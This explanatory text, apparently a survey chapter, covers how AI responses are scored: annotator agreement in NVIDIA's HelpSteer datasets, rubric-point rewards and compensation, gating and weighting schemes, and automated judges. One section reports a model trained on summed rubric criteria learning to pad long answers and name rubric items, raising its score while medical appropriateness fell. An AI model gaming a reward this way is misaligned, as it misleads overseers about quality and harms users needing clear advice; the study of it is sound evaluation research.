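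Wang and colleagues chose quadratic weights because the scores are ordinal, and a gap of four levels should count for much more than a gap of one. But squaring the gap treats the levels as evenly spaced, because a two-level disagreement counts exactly four times as much as a one-level disagreement, wherever it falls on the scale.

### What raised the agreement

Wang and colleagues report kappa at three stages of the HelpSteer2 project:

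| Attribute | First collection | After improvements | Final data | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.33 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.32 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.26 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.21 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.13 |

The anchors were nearly the same as in 2023, so better anchors are unlikely to explain the rise. The team took several other steps between the first and second columns. They clarified difficult cases with Scale AI, such as whether a rater should consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging coherence, and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. Reviewers checked every rating at least twice. Scale AI also removed ratings from people it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. Where a response had up to five ratings, the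 team kept only the three that agreed most closely.

Clearer guidance can bring raters' judgements closer together, whereas keeping only the ratings that are close to each other raises kappa without changing anyone's judgement. If five people pick levels from 0 to 4 at random, without reading the response, at least three of their picks will be within one point of each other about 89% of the time. Anyone who saw only those three would think the raters had broadly agreed.

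The third column differs from the second only because the team dropped about 10% of the samples, those where the remaining raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and for correctness, which correlates very closely with helpfulness in this dataset, but by only 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. One would expect this, since the filter used only helpfulness ratings. By the end, Scale AI and the NVIDIA team had together excluded roughly half of all the ratings.

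A companion paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), shows more clearly how much selecting annotations can raise agreement. Raters compared the two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Kappa for the raw comparisons was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when the team kept only the three most similar comparisons for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart. Dropping the pairs with an overall score of zero raised it to 0.878.

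So selection alone added 0.35 to kappa in the comparisons, slightly more than the total rise of 0.33 for helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. The clearer guidance may still have helped, since kappa for coherence more than doubled between the first two columns and one of the clarifications was about coherence. But the published figures aren't enough to work out how much of the rise came from guidance.

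There is a reasonable case for dropping ratings, because some raters are careless and a model trained on their scores learns from noise. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, Llama 3 70B chose the better response in 88.8% of cases when trained on HelpSteer2 and in 66.1% when trained on HelpSteer. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so cleaner ratings probably explain only part of the gap.

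Still, the kappa of 0.791 describes only the ratings that were kept, so a new team using the same anchors would probably have a lower kappa. Averaging scores across raters is an alternative that keeps every rating. If a single rater's reliability is about 0.465, as in the first collection, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.72 for the mean of three raters and 0.81 for the mean of five, provided their errors are independent.

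### Scores relative to the neighbouring response

Wang and colleagues had raters score two responses in a row because they thought it would make the scores better calibrated. If one response is much better than the other, its score should be much higher. But scoring them back to back may also change what the scores mean, because the anchors describe each response on its own. Two good responses should both get a 4, and two poor ones should both get a 1.

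Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, calculated the share of variation in helpfulness scores that lies between prompts. In HelpSteer's validation set, where a rater scored each response independently, the share was 0.26, so some prompts tended to get better responses than others. In HelpSteer2's validation set it was close to zero, so one response's score is almost no help in predicting the score of the other response to the same prompt.

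Raters who see two responses together may be spreading their scores apart to mark the difference. Alternatively, the responses themselves may differ more in HelpSteer2, where the two for each prompt always came from different sources, than in HelpSteer, where all four came from one model. If the raters were comparing, a 3 in HelpSteer2 partly means "better than the other one", and 3s from different prompts do not mean quite the same thing.

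### Scores that bunch together

Coherence has the lowest agreement in HelpSteer2 at the first two stages and is nearly level with complexity at the end. Part of the reason is that almost every response is coherent. The average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4, so if all the scores are whole numbers, at least 64% are 4s. The standard deviation is 0.65, about half that of helpfulness. Raters have few real differences to agree about, as in the example where kappa fell to −0.33.

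A year earlier, the average coherence score in HelpSteer was 3.30, and Wang and colleagues attribute the later rise to stronger models. A constructed scale can become less useful as models improve, because anchors that separate one generation's responses may put nearly all of the next generation's at the top. The developer can then write stricter anchors, but the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones. They can also stop using the scale, which is sensible if coherence no longer varies enough to matter.

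Scores can also bunch at both ends of a scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) rated questions that reviewers and language models had asked about scientific papers. They first scored each question from 1 to 5 on the effort it demands, its use of evidence from the paper, and its grounding in the paper's content. After a quarter of the ratings, more than 85% of the scores were either 1 or 5, and the researchers switched to scoring each quality 0 or 1.

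The raters may have avoided scores of 2, 3 and 4 because the qualities are close to yes-or-no matters. A question, for example, either points to a particular result in the paper or it doesn't. In that case, switching to 0 or 1 loses very little information. But the raters may instead have had no clear idea of what a 2, 3 or 4 looked like, and then the switch hides real differences of degree that better anchors might have captured. A developer could find out by giving raters several items that experts have placed in the middle of the scale and seeing whether the raters can put them in order.

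### Error and taste

Two careful raters can understand the anchors in the same way and still score a response differently because they want different things from it, as people often do with tone. Wang and colleagues allowed differences of up to two points in HelpSteer2, partly because some disagreement comes from individual preference and not from a misunderstanding of the task.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), two people rated each Korean-language response from 1 to 5, using a scoring rubric and a model answer for each question. The two scores were the same or one point apart in 84% of cases, and the researchers attributed these small differences to the subjectivity of the task. In 8% of cases the scores were more than two points apart. Many of those came from people who had given a string of identical scores very quickly, or who had spent more than 1,000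 seconds on one response. This suggests that large gaps are often due to carelessness, though the size of a gap doesn't prove its cause.

A filter that keeps the closest ratings can remove reasoned disagreement as well as careless ratings. Suppose five people give a response 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1. The filter keeps the first three, and the response gets a score of about 4. This improves the score if the other two raters were careless, but if they disliked the response for a good reason, the dataset records the majority's taste as though everyone shared it. HelpSteer's raters all lived in the United States, and Wang and colleagues warned that people elsewhere may have different ideas of what is helpful.

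One way to tell a careless rater from one with unusual taste is to ask the same person to rate the output again some weeks later. A careless rater will often give a different score, while someone with unusual taste will give the same one. If the unusual score is repeated, the developer may need separate scales for different kinds of user, since averaging a 4 and a 1 gives a 2.5 that describes neither person's experience.

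### From levels to comparisons and yes-or-no principles

HelpSteer2-Preference shows another limit of five-level scales. Among pairs of responses with the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even when one is plainly better, and a five-level scale cannot record that difference.

NVIDIA's next release of this kind, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), relied on comparisons. It contains 40,476 of them, collected from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, including people with science degrees and working software engineers. Kappa was 0.890, after the same sort of filtering as before. Raters comparing two responses don't have to decide what a 3 means, but their comparisons don't show whether either response is good.

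A comparison scale is still a constructed scale, because someone has to decide when "better" becomes "much better". Raters from Scale AI most often called one response "better". Raters from a second company, Translated, handled prompts in languages other than English. They gave more hedged answers, and their overall scores clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, although Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

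In a second paper from the same year, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the team dropped levels altogether. They argue that raters disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and that narrow qualities make this worse because it is hard to distinguish a concise response from a very concise one. They had a language model turn human raters' written comments into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the information was accurate or the code readable. They excluded "helpfulness" because it is an overall verdict rather than a particular principle.

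They also excluded the 13.8% of cases in which a response only partly satisfied a principle, reasoning that words such as "slightly" mean different things to different people. They then kept a principle only if every other rater had mentioned something similar. This cut the collection from 1.2 million principles to about 100,000.

Replacing a five-level scale with yes-or-no answers removes three of its four boundaries, but a rater still has to decide how many words are too many for "concise". The responses closest to that boundary are likely to be "partly" concise, and those are missing from the data. A reward model trained on the rest will still have to score responses like them.

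Raters can disagree even on a yes-or-no question. Three volunteers checked whether 126 of the extracted principles and answers matched the original comments, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.447 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. This may be partly because most of the answers were the same, which lowers kappa as it does for coherence. A majority of the volunteers accepted the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

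Single responses still receive scores, but models now produce many of them. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model partly on HelpSteer3 data. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), trained with the HelpSteer3 method, reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score, and ranks them.

Work with automated judges also uses the five HelpSteer attributes, though the scales vary. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels for each attribute. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5.4 score the same attributes from 0 to 9. It counts only helpfulness, correctness and coherence towards a response's quality, and treats complexity and verbosity as descriptions, since more of either isn't always better. *CDR-Bench*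 (2026), a test of how well models carry out data-processing instructions, keeps the 0 to 4 range, so a 4 is the top score there but below the midpoint of the 0 to 9 scale.

The meaning of an attribute can also change. *CDR-Bench* defines complexity as the intellectual depth needed to write the response, and the 2023 paper introduces it the same way. But the anchors that NVIDIA's raters used are largely about vocabulary, ranging from words a child can follow to the professional language of a lawyer or doctor. A response that explains curved spacetime in plain words would score high under the definition and low under the anchors. A judge that follows the definition could rate such a response correctly and still disagree with the human score.

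## Rubric points

A rubric replaces one difficult rating, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5, with a list of smaller yes-or-no judgements. Some criteria describe things the response should avoid and carry negative points. A judge, usually a language model, gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a single score.

### From verdicts to a reward

The usual formula, as set out in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), divides the points a response earns by the most it could have earned:

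R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (sum of the positive points)

Here w₁ is the number of points for the first criterion, and s₁ is 1 if the judge's verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. The division keeps rewards in the same range whether a prompt has seven criteria or thirty. A last step, called clipping, replaces any result below 0 with 0.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets, and the rubric has four requirements and one penalty:

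| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor first | +4 | Yes | No |
| Explains the risk clearly | +3 | No | Yes |
| Cites a source | +2 | No | Yes |
| Is under 200 words | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends more than the maximum dose on the packet | −5 | No | No |

The positive points add up to 10. Response A earns 5 of them and gets 0.5, while response B earns 6 and gets 0.6. If B also recommended too high a dose, it would fall to 0.1. A short response that does nothing except recommend too high a dose totals −4, which clipping raises to 0, the same reward as a long, useless response that recommends nothing. A blank reply gets 0.1 because it is under 200 words.

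Rubrics can give a better training signal than a bare rating. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% after training on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, and 35.9% when the judge also had a rubric for each prompt. Part of this gain came from the reference answers that the rubrics drew on, since the model scored 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer but no rubric.

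In that experiment the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so the criteria worked as anchors for a constructed scale. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge rate each criterion separately and combining the verdicts in a weighted sum, which did somewhat less well overall. The weighted sum has become the default, and it lets developers see which criteria earned the points.

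### Natural, constructed and proxy criteria in one rubric

The ibuprofen rubric mixes all three kinds of scale. "Is under 200 words" is a natural scale for brevity, reduced to a single threshold. "Explains the risk clearly" is a constructed scale with two levels, because someone has to decide how clear the explanation must be to pass. "Cites a source" is a proxy for accuracy, since a response can cite a page that doesn't support its claim. The first and last criteria are proxies for the user's safety, which depends on whether they ask the pharmacist and how many tablets they take. Recording every verdict as a 0 or 1 hides which kind of scale it came from.

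Published rubrics are just as mixed. In one example from Gunjal and colleagues' medical set, the prompt describes a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer works out a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts) but recommends starting with about 150. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for this set. The table sorts this one by the objective that each criterion seems to serve:

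| Criterion | Points | Likely objective | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | The right dose | Natural |
| Uses the formula: base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 5 | The right dose | Proxy |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 | A reader who understands the dose | Constructed |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 is 780 | 3 | Sound reasoning | Proxy |
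| Works the patient's weight and blood values into the explanation | 3 | Advice that fits the patient | Proxy |
| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | 2 | A correct reading of the test | Natural |
| Leaves out the risks of overcorrection while recommending the full amount | −1 | No harm to the patient | Proxy |

On this reading, proxies account for 11 of the 22 positive points, natural scales for 7 and the constructed scale for 4. Some of these classifications depend on the objective. The formula, for instance, would be a direct measure if the aim were to teach the method, but it is a poor measure of a safe dose because it gives more than five times the recommended amount. Even the first criterion isn't purely natural, since someone has to decide whether 200 is "about 150".

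A chemistry rubric from the same paper's science set has other problems. One criterion, worth 4 of 24 positive points, requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, a word copied from the question that is probably a garbled "emulsifiers". The rubric's one-point penalty is also worded backwards. Its heading names a mistake, but its description is worded as a requirement that the response "must not" make the mistake, so a judge who took it literally would deduct a point from a correct response. For training, Gunjal and colleagues treated penalties as positive requirements, giving points for avoiding the mistake.

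Separating the kinds is useful because a program can check some criteria more dependably than a judge can. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, did this for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, a language model copies the value out of the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that instead. A judge handles the remaining criteria. A program could check about 61% of the 58,224 criteria in the judge's training data.

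### What the points mean

With a Likert scale, a developer can change the weight on helpfulness without changing what a 4 for helpfulness means. Rubric points both define the scale and set the weights. The 4 points for sending the user to a pharmacist help define the scale because the total is a count of such points, and they also set how much that advice counts relative to everything else on the list.

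The total therefore depends on how finely the author divided each concern. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric's author replaces "explains the risk clearly" with three criteria worth 3 points each, on blood pressure, on the kidneys and on who is most at risk. The pharmacist criterion is still worth 4 points, but its share of the positive total drops from 40% to 25%. If response A meets none of the new criteria, its reward falls from 0.5 to 0.31, although the response has not changed. A reward of 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without reading the criteria, and the same reward on another prompt may describe a much better or worse response.

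*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of spreadsheets built by AI agents, guards against this by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the total, set by finance experts. Adding criteria to a category divides its share more finely but doesn't raise it. When all 129 criteria are used, individual weights range from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

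Overlapping criteria also distort the weights. In the bicarbonate rubric, a single line of arithmetic can earn both the 5 points for the formula and the 3 for the worked calculation. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example in which a response that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours loses to a less informative one, because the less informative response makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. To correct this, they have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and choose which matters more for the prompt. They present each pair in both orders and count a preference only if it is the same both times. They then calculate the weights that best fit all the comparisons. Scoring with these weights identified the better response more often than scoring with equal weights.

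Other results suggest that weights matter less than one might expect. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent gain from reweighting the criteria or adding up the verdicts in a hierarchy. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, their model's score on HealthBench rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Criteria worth equal points can also differ in influence, because a judge that gives graded scores may leave a wider gap between good and bad responses on one criterion than on another (*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, 2026).

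### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

In the ibuprofen example, response B scored higher than response A even though it left out the most important advice. An explanation and a citation made up for the 4 points it lost. This is called compensation, and every weighted sum allows it. Decision makers often want compensation, for example when less damage to a forest makes up for a slightly more expensive power plant site. It is a problem when one criterion is so important that the others are worth little without it.

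Yang and colleagues give a simple example in which rubric points have equal weights. A response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than one that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing.

The bicarbonate rubric has a more dangerous version of the same problem. A response could use the formula, show the arithmetic, repeat the patient's values, recognise severe acidosis, and then recommend all 780 mEq in four hours with no warning. It would earn 13 points and lose 1, scoring 12/22, or 0.55. A response containing only "give about 150 mEq over the first four hours" would score 5/22, or 0.23. Gunjal and colleagues trained with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With those weights the rewards are 0.51 and 0.36, so the response recommending the overdose still scores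 higher.

Training makes compensation more likely, because some points are much easier to earn than others. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models soon meet the easy criteria while the hard ones lag behind. With fixed weights, a polished response can outscore one that meets the decisive requirement. Their method shifts weight during training towards criteria that the model's better responses still miss. It beat the best fixed weighting by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average, depending on the model.

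### An experiment with medical rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the criteria the same and changes only how their scores are combined, to test whether summing them does harm. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts with rubrics of roughly 20 to 30 criteria. They used GRPO, which generates several responses to each prompt (here eight) and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

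They then measured two things on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on rubrics written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that played no part in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. A judge from a different model family than the training judge scored both. The figures for the trained models are averages over three runs:

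| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, where all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten as short descriptions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

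Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical responses, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference.

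Halving the length limit made responses 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The new weights tripled the points for critical criteria and removed the points for formatting and duplicates, but they didn't help either. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss.

The last row of the table is the researchers' own method, ProRubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what to do next. It rewrites each group as a short description that ends by stating what would make a response fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the response earns the group's combined points only if it satisfies the whole description.

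Grouping criteria so that all of them must be met to earn the points changes how much each one adds to the expected reward. Suppose three criteria carry equal points, and the model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. If the points are summed, a one-percentage-point rise in any of these rates adds a third of a percentage point to the expected reward, so the model might as well improve on whichever criterion is easiest. If all three must be met, and the verdicts are independent, the same rise adds only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of a percentage point for an easy criterion, but 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard one.

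The researchers saw this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and scored them again on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an item from the rubric without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

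The mix of scales helps to explain why medicine fared worst. Many medical criteria require the response to mention something, which is a proxy for dealing with it properly. The science rubrics more often required a derivation, and naming an item in science left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The researchers applied the same measure of appropriateness to every field. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. It still fell in science because the science rubrics also gave points for correct material that nobody had requested.

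ProRubric reduces compensation but doesn't eliminate it, because the reward still sums the groups. Its responses were more than three times as long as the untrained model's, and their appropriateness was still 17 points lower. Asking the judge for one overall rating did about as well, without any rewriting.

These results don't contradict *From Structure to Validity*, which found little benefit from combining the same verdicts differently. That paper compared ways of scoring responses when nobody was trying to raise the total, whereas a model in training has hundreds of rounds to learn which points are easiest to earn.

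### Gates on essential criteria

A rubric can prevent compensation more directly by giving zero reward for failing any essential criterion, however well the agent does on the rest. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, multiplies the weighted sum by G, which is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues use a slightly more lenient gate, because their criteria can earn partial credit. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. Their system raised average scores on 15 visual tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. The gate was one of several changes, so its contribution is unclear.

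Gates have often done worse than plain sums when researchers have compared the two. Huang and colleagues tried a veto rule and a rule based on the lowest-scoring criterion. On Qwen3-8B, these averaged 53.7 and 54.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 58.0 for equal weights, and both also did worse than equal weights on a smaller and a larger model. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found a smaller gap on one model, where strict gates scored 64.0 and the sum scored 66.4.

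One likely reason is that gates magnify the judge's mistakes. If a response meets five essential criteria and the judge recognises each of them 95% of the time, independently, the response passes the gate only 77% of the time. Gates also reduce the training signal. When all eight responses to a prompt get zero, the rewards give GRPO no basis for favouring any of them. Merging all the criteria into one group had a similar effect in the medical experiment, where every response in a set received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets.

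The choice of test matters too. Lv and colleagues used benchmarks that score responses with rubrics, and a model trained on a sum can do well on such a benchmark by offsetting failures on some criteria with points from others. The large loss in the medical experiment was detected only because the experiment also used criteria of a different sort. This objection is weaker against Huang and colleagues, whose benchmarks included general comparisons between responses.

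### Prerequisites between criteria

Lv and colleagues proposed GEAR, a softer alternative to gates, for criteria that deserve credit only if another criterion holds. A language model draws a graph for each rubric, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. A criterion loses part of its credit when its prerequisite looks unmet.

In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, explaining why doctors start with a partial dose is of little use if the response then recommends the full one. Let p be the judge's score for the explanation, from 0 to 1, and q the score for the dose. The adjusted score for the explanation is:

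p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set it at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when a criterion applies only in certain circumstances. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical warning makes sense only if the response gives medical advice. If the explanation scores 0.9 and its strong prerequisite, the dose, scores 0.1, the explanation's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A plain sum would use 0.9, and a strict gate would use 0. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

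GEAR averaged 72.6 over three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, compared with 66.4 for the plain sum on the same model. A second model improved by a similar amount. The arrows have to be in sensible places, since a graph with random arrows did slightly worse on the medical benchmark than no graph. Writing the conditions into the criteria and using a plain sum gave about half the benefit, so some of the problem was the wording. In blind pairwise comparisons, people preferred GEAR's responses in 73% of the cases where they had a preference.

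Two annotators checked 180 of the arrows and accepted 92% of them, but they didn't look for arrows that the language model had missed. The method also handles only one kind of relation, in which an unmet prerequisite lowers the credit for something else. It can't represent alternative criteria, where a good response needs to meet only one of the two. And it doesn't stop compensation between criteria that no arrow connects, so a friendly closing could still partly make up for the wrong capital of France.

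### One quality behind the verdicts

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, set the points aside and treat the verdicts as evidence. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, resembles a way of marking exams in which the examiner estimates a student's ability from which questions they got right, without adding up marks. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. If z is the quality of a response, then:

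probability of meeting the criterion = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when quality matches difficulty. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's text, and updates them as the model changes. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, with a pull towards the average.

In one example, three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each has a discrimination of 1, and quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A response that meets only the two easier criteria gets a quality estimate of about 0.34, and one that meets only the two harder ones gets about 0.25. Adding up equal points for each criterion would give both responses two-thirds of the total. The second response gets a lower estimate because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence of poor quality.

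On Qwen3.5-4B, training on these estimates instead of the plain sum raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points, averaged across four datasets. On two other models, the results were about the same as with the plain sum, 0.2 points lower on one and 0.1 higher on the other. Each condition had a single training run, so some of the 1.7 points may be due to chance. The method is perhaps more useful for reducing the number of criteria used. It can select the criteria that would be most informative about the current responses, and with half of the criteria it came within 0.1 points of a plain sum that used them all.

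The method assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as one shared quality rises, and that the verdicts are otherwise independent. Yazdani and colleagues tested the second assumption and found that the estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Most of the rest was between criteria with similar wording. The method partly double-counts such criteria, much as a sum of the verdicts does.

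The first assumption is harder to accept for a rubric that mixes objectives. A more thorough response is more likely to explain the risk clearly and less likely to stay under 200 words, so the chances of meeting the two criteria don't rise together. Difficulty also differs from importance. If most responses miss the urgent referral, the method treats it as a hard criterion, and missing it lowers the estimate very little, even if the referral is the one thing the patient needs. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs could have several quality estimates. A developer would then have to decide how to combine them.

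## Ratings by automated judges

An automated judge can apply the same Likert scale or rubric as a person at a small fraction of the cost. Its scores have the same form as a human rater's, but what they measure is less clear. The judge could be another rater using the constructed scale, or its scores could be a proxy for the scores people would have given.

### Another rater, or a proxy for human raters

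If the judge is another rater, it should be assessed on how well it applies the anchors. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of questions for people who use automated judges, takes roughly this approach. Someone first gives a broad concept such as helpfulness a specific definition, and the judge's scores are valid if readers can meaningfully interpret them in terms of that definition. Human raters have no special authority under this approach, so if the anchors allow at most a 2 for a response with a false claim, and the judge notices a false claim that three people missed, the judge's 2 is the better rating. Evidence of validity is that the judge's scores stay the same when someone rewords its instructions without changing their meaning, and change when the response changes in a way that matters under the anchors.

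When an automated judge's score is a proxy, the developer uses it to estimate what people would say because asking people costs more. Besides being consistent, the judge's scores must have a known relationship to human scores or gold labels (labels known to be correct), and that relationship must hold for the responses the judge will score later.

Whether an automated judge is a rater or a source of proxy scores depends on the objective, as it did for tons of carbon monoxide. If a developer wants to know whether a response meets a written standard, the judge is a rater, as a person would be, and either may be wrong. If the developer wants to know what users will think of the response, the judge's score is a proxy.

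For yes-or-no verdicts, two error rates describe the link. False acceptance is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met, and false rejection is the share of met criteria that it marks as unmet. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the equivalent of these rates from a calibration set, a sample labelled by both people and the judge. If p is the true share of criteria met, then on average:

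judge's pass rate = p × (1 − false rejection) + (1 − p) × false acceptance

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of unmet criteria and never rejects a met one. A model that meets 90% of its criteria then has a pass rate of 91%, and one that meets 40% has a pass rate of 46%, so the judge's errors raise the weaker model's score more. A developer who knows the error rates can calculate the true rate, which for the weaker model is (0.46 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.40.

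The correction works only if the error rates hold for the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for several models without justification. If the judge accepts 20% of the weaker model's unmet criteria, perhaps because that model writes more persuasively, the raw pass rate is 52%, and the same correction gives 47% instead of 40%.

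### The same items on three ranges

A simple way to test a judge is to change only the range of the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six language models and 12 graduate students score 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from comparing the meaning of two sentences to rating summaries. Raters could use fractions, so the 0–5 scale could be as fine as the 0–100 scale.

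The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. It resembles the formula for reliability but also counts differences in leniency as error:

intraclass correlation = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Item variance comes from real differences between the items, and rater variance comes from some raters scoring everything higher than others. Suppose people give three responses 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.67 because the judge scores every response one point higher. If the human scores were 1, 3 and 5 and the judge's were 2, 4 and 6, the judge would be just as lenient, but the intraclass correlation would be 0.89 because the responses differ more.

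| Range | Reliability of the people's average | Reliability of the judges' average | Agreement between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues conclude that judges match people best on the 0–5 scale. Its lead over 0–100 is only 0.013, which could easily be chance with 150 items. The best range also varied between benchmarks; it was 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for MT-Bench.

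The choice of task mattered much more. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the judges' average fell to 0.573 for summaries and 0.632 for MT-Bench, while that of the human raters' average stayed at 0.930 and 0.899. The Spearman–Brown formula converts 0.573 for six judges to about 0.18 for one, so most of the variance in a single judge's scores for summaries was noise. The pooled figure of 0.944 is higher because it also covers tasks such as rating toxicity, where items differ widely and judges agree on which are worse.

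Measured agreement between automated judges and people depends partly on how much the rated items vary. For both sentence similarity and summaries, the judges' average score differed from the people's average by about 10% of the range. But the intraclass correlation was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.582 for summaries, probably because the summaries differed less in quality.

Individual judges also scored inconsistently when the range changed. After rescaling, the agreement between a judge's own scores on the three ranges averaged 0.949 for toxicity but 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B, the smallest judge, reached only 0.479. Missing anchors may be part of the cause. The prompt for summaries, for example, names four qualities but describes the scale only as running from 0 (lowest) to 5 (highest). It doesn't define a 3, so a judge may interpret that score differently when the top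 score is 10. The models in this study are well behind the current best, so newer judges may be more consistent.

### Small changes to the judge's prompt

Choi and colleagues first test a judge's consistency, and interpret its agreement with people only if it passes. They gave seven judges each prompt in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their statistical model, from item response theory, separates the quality of a response from the effect of the wording:

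probability of a score of k or more = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

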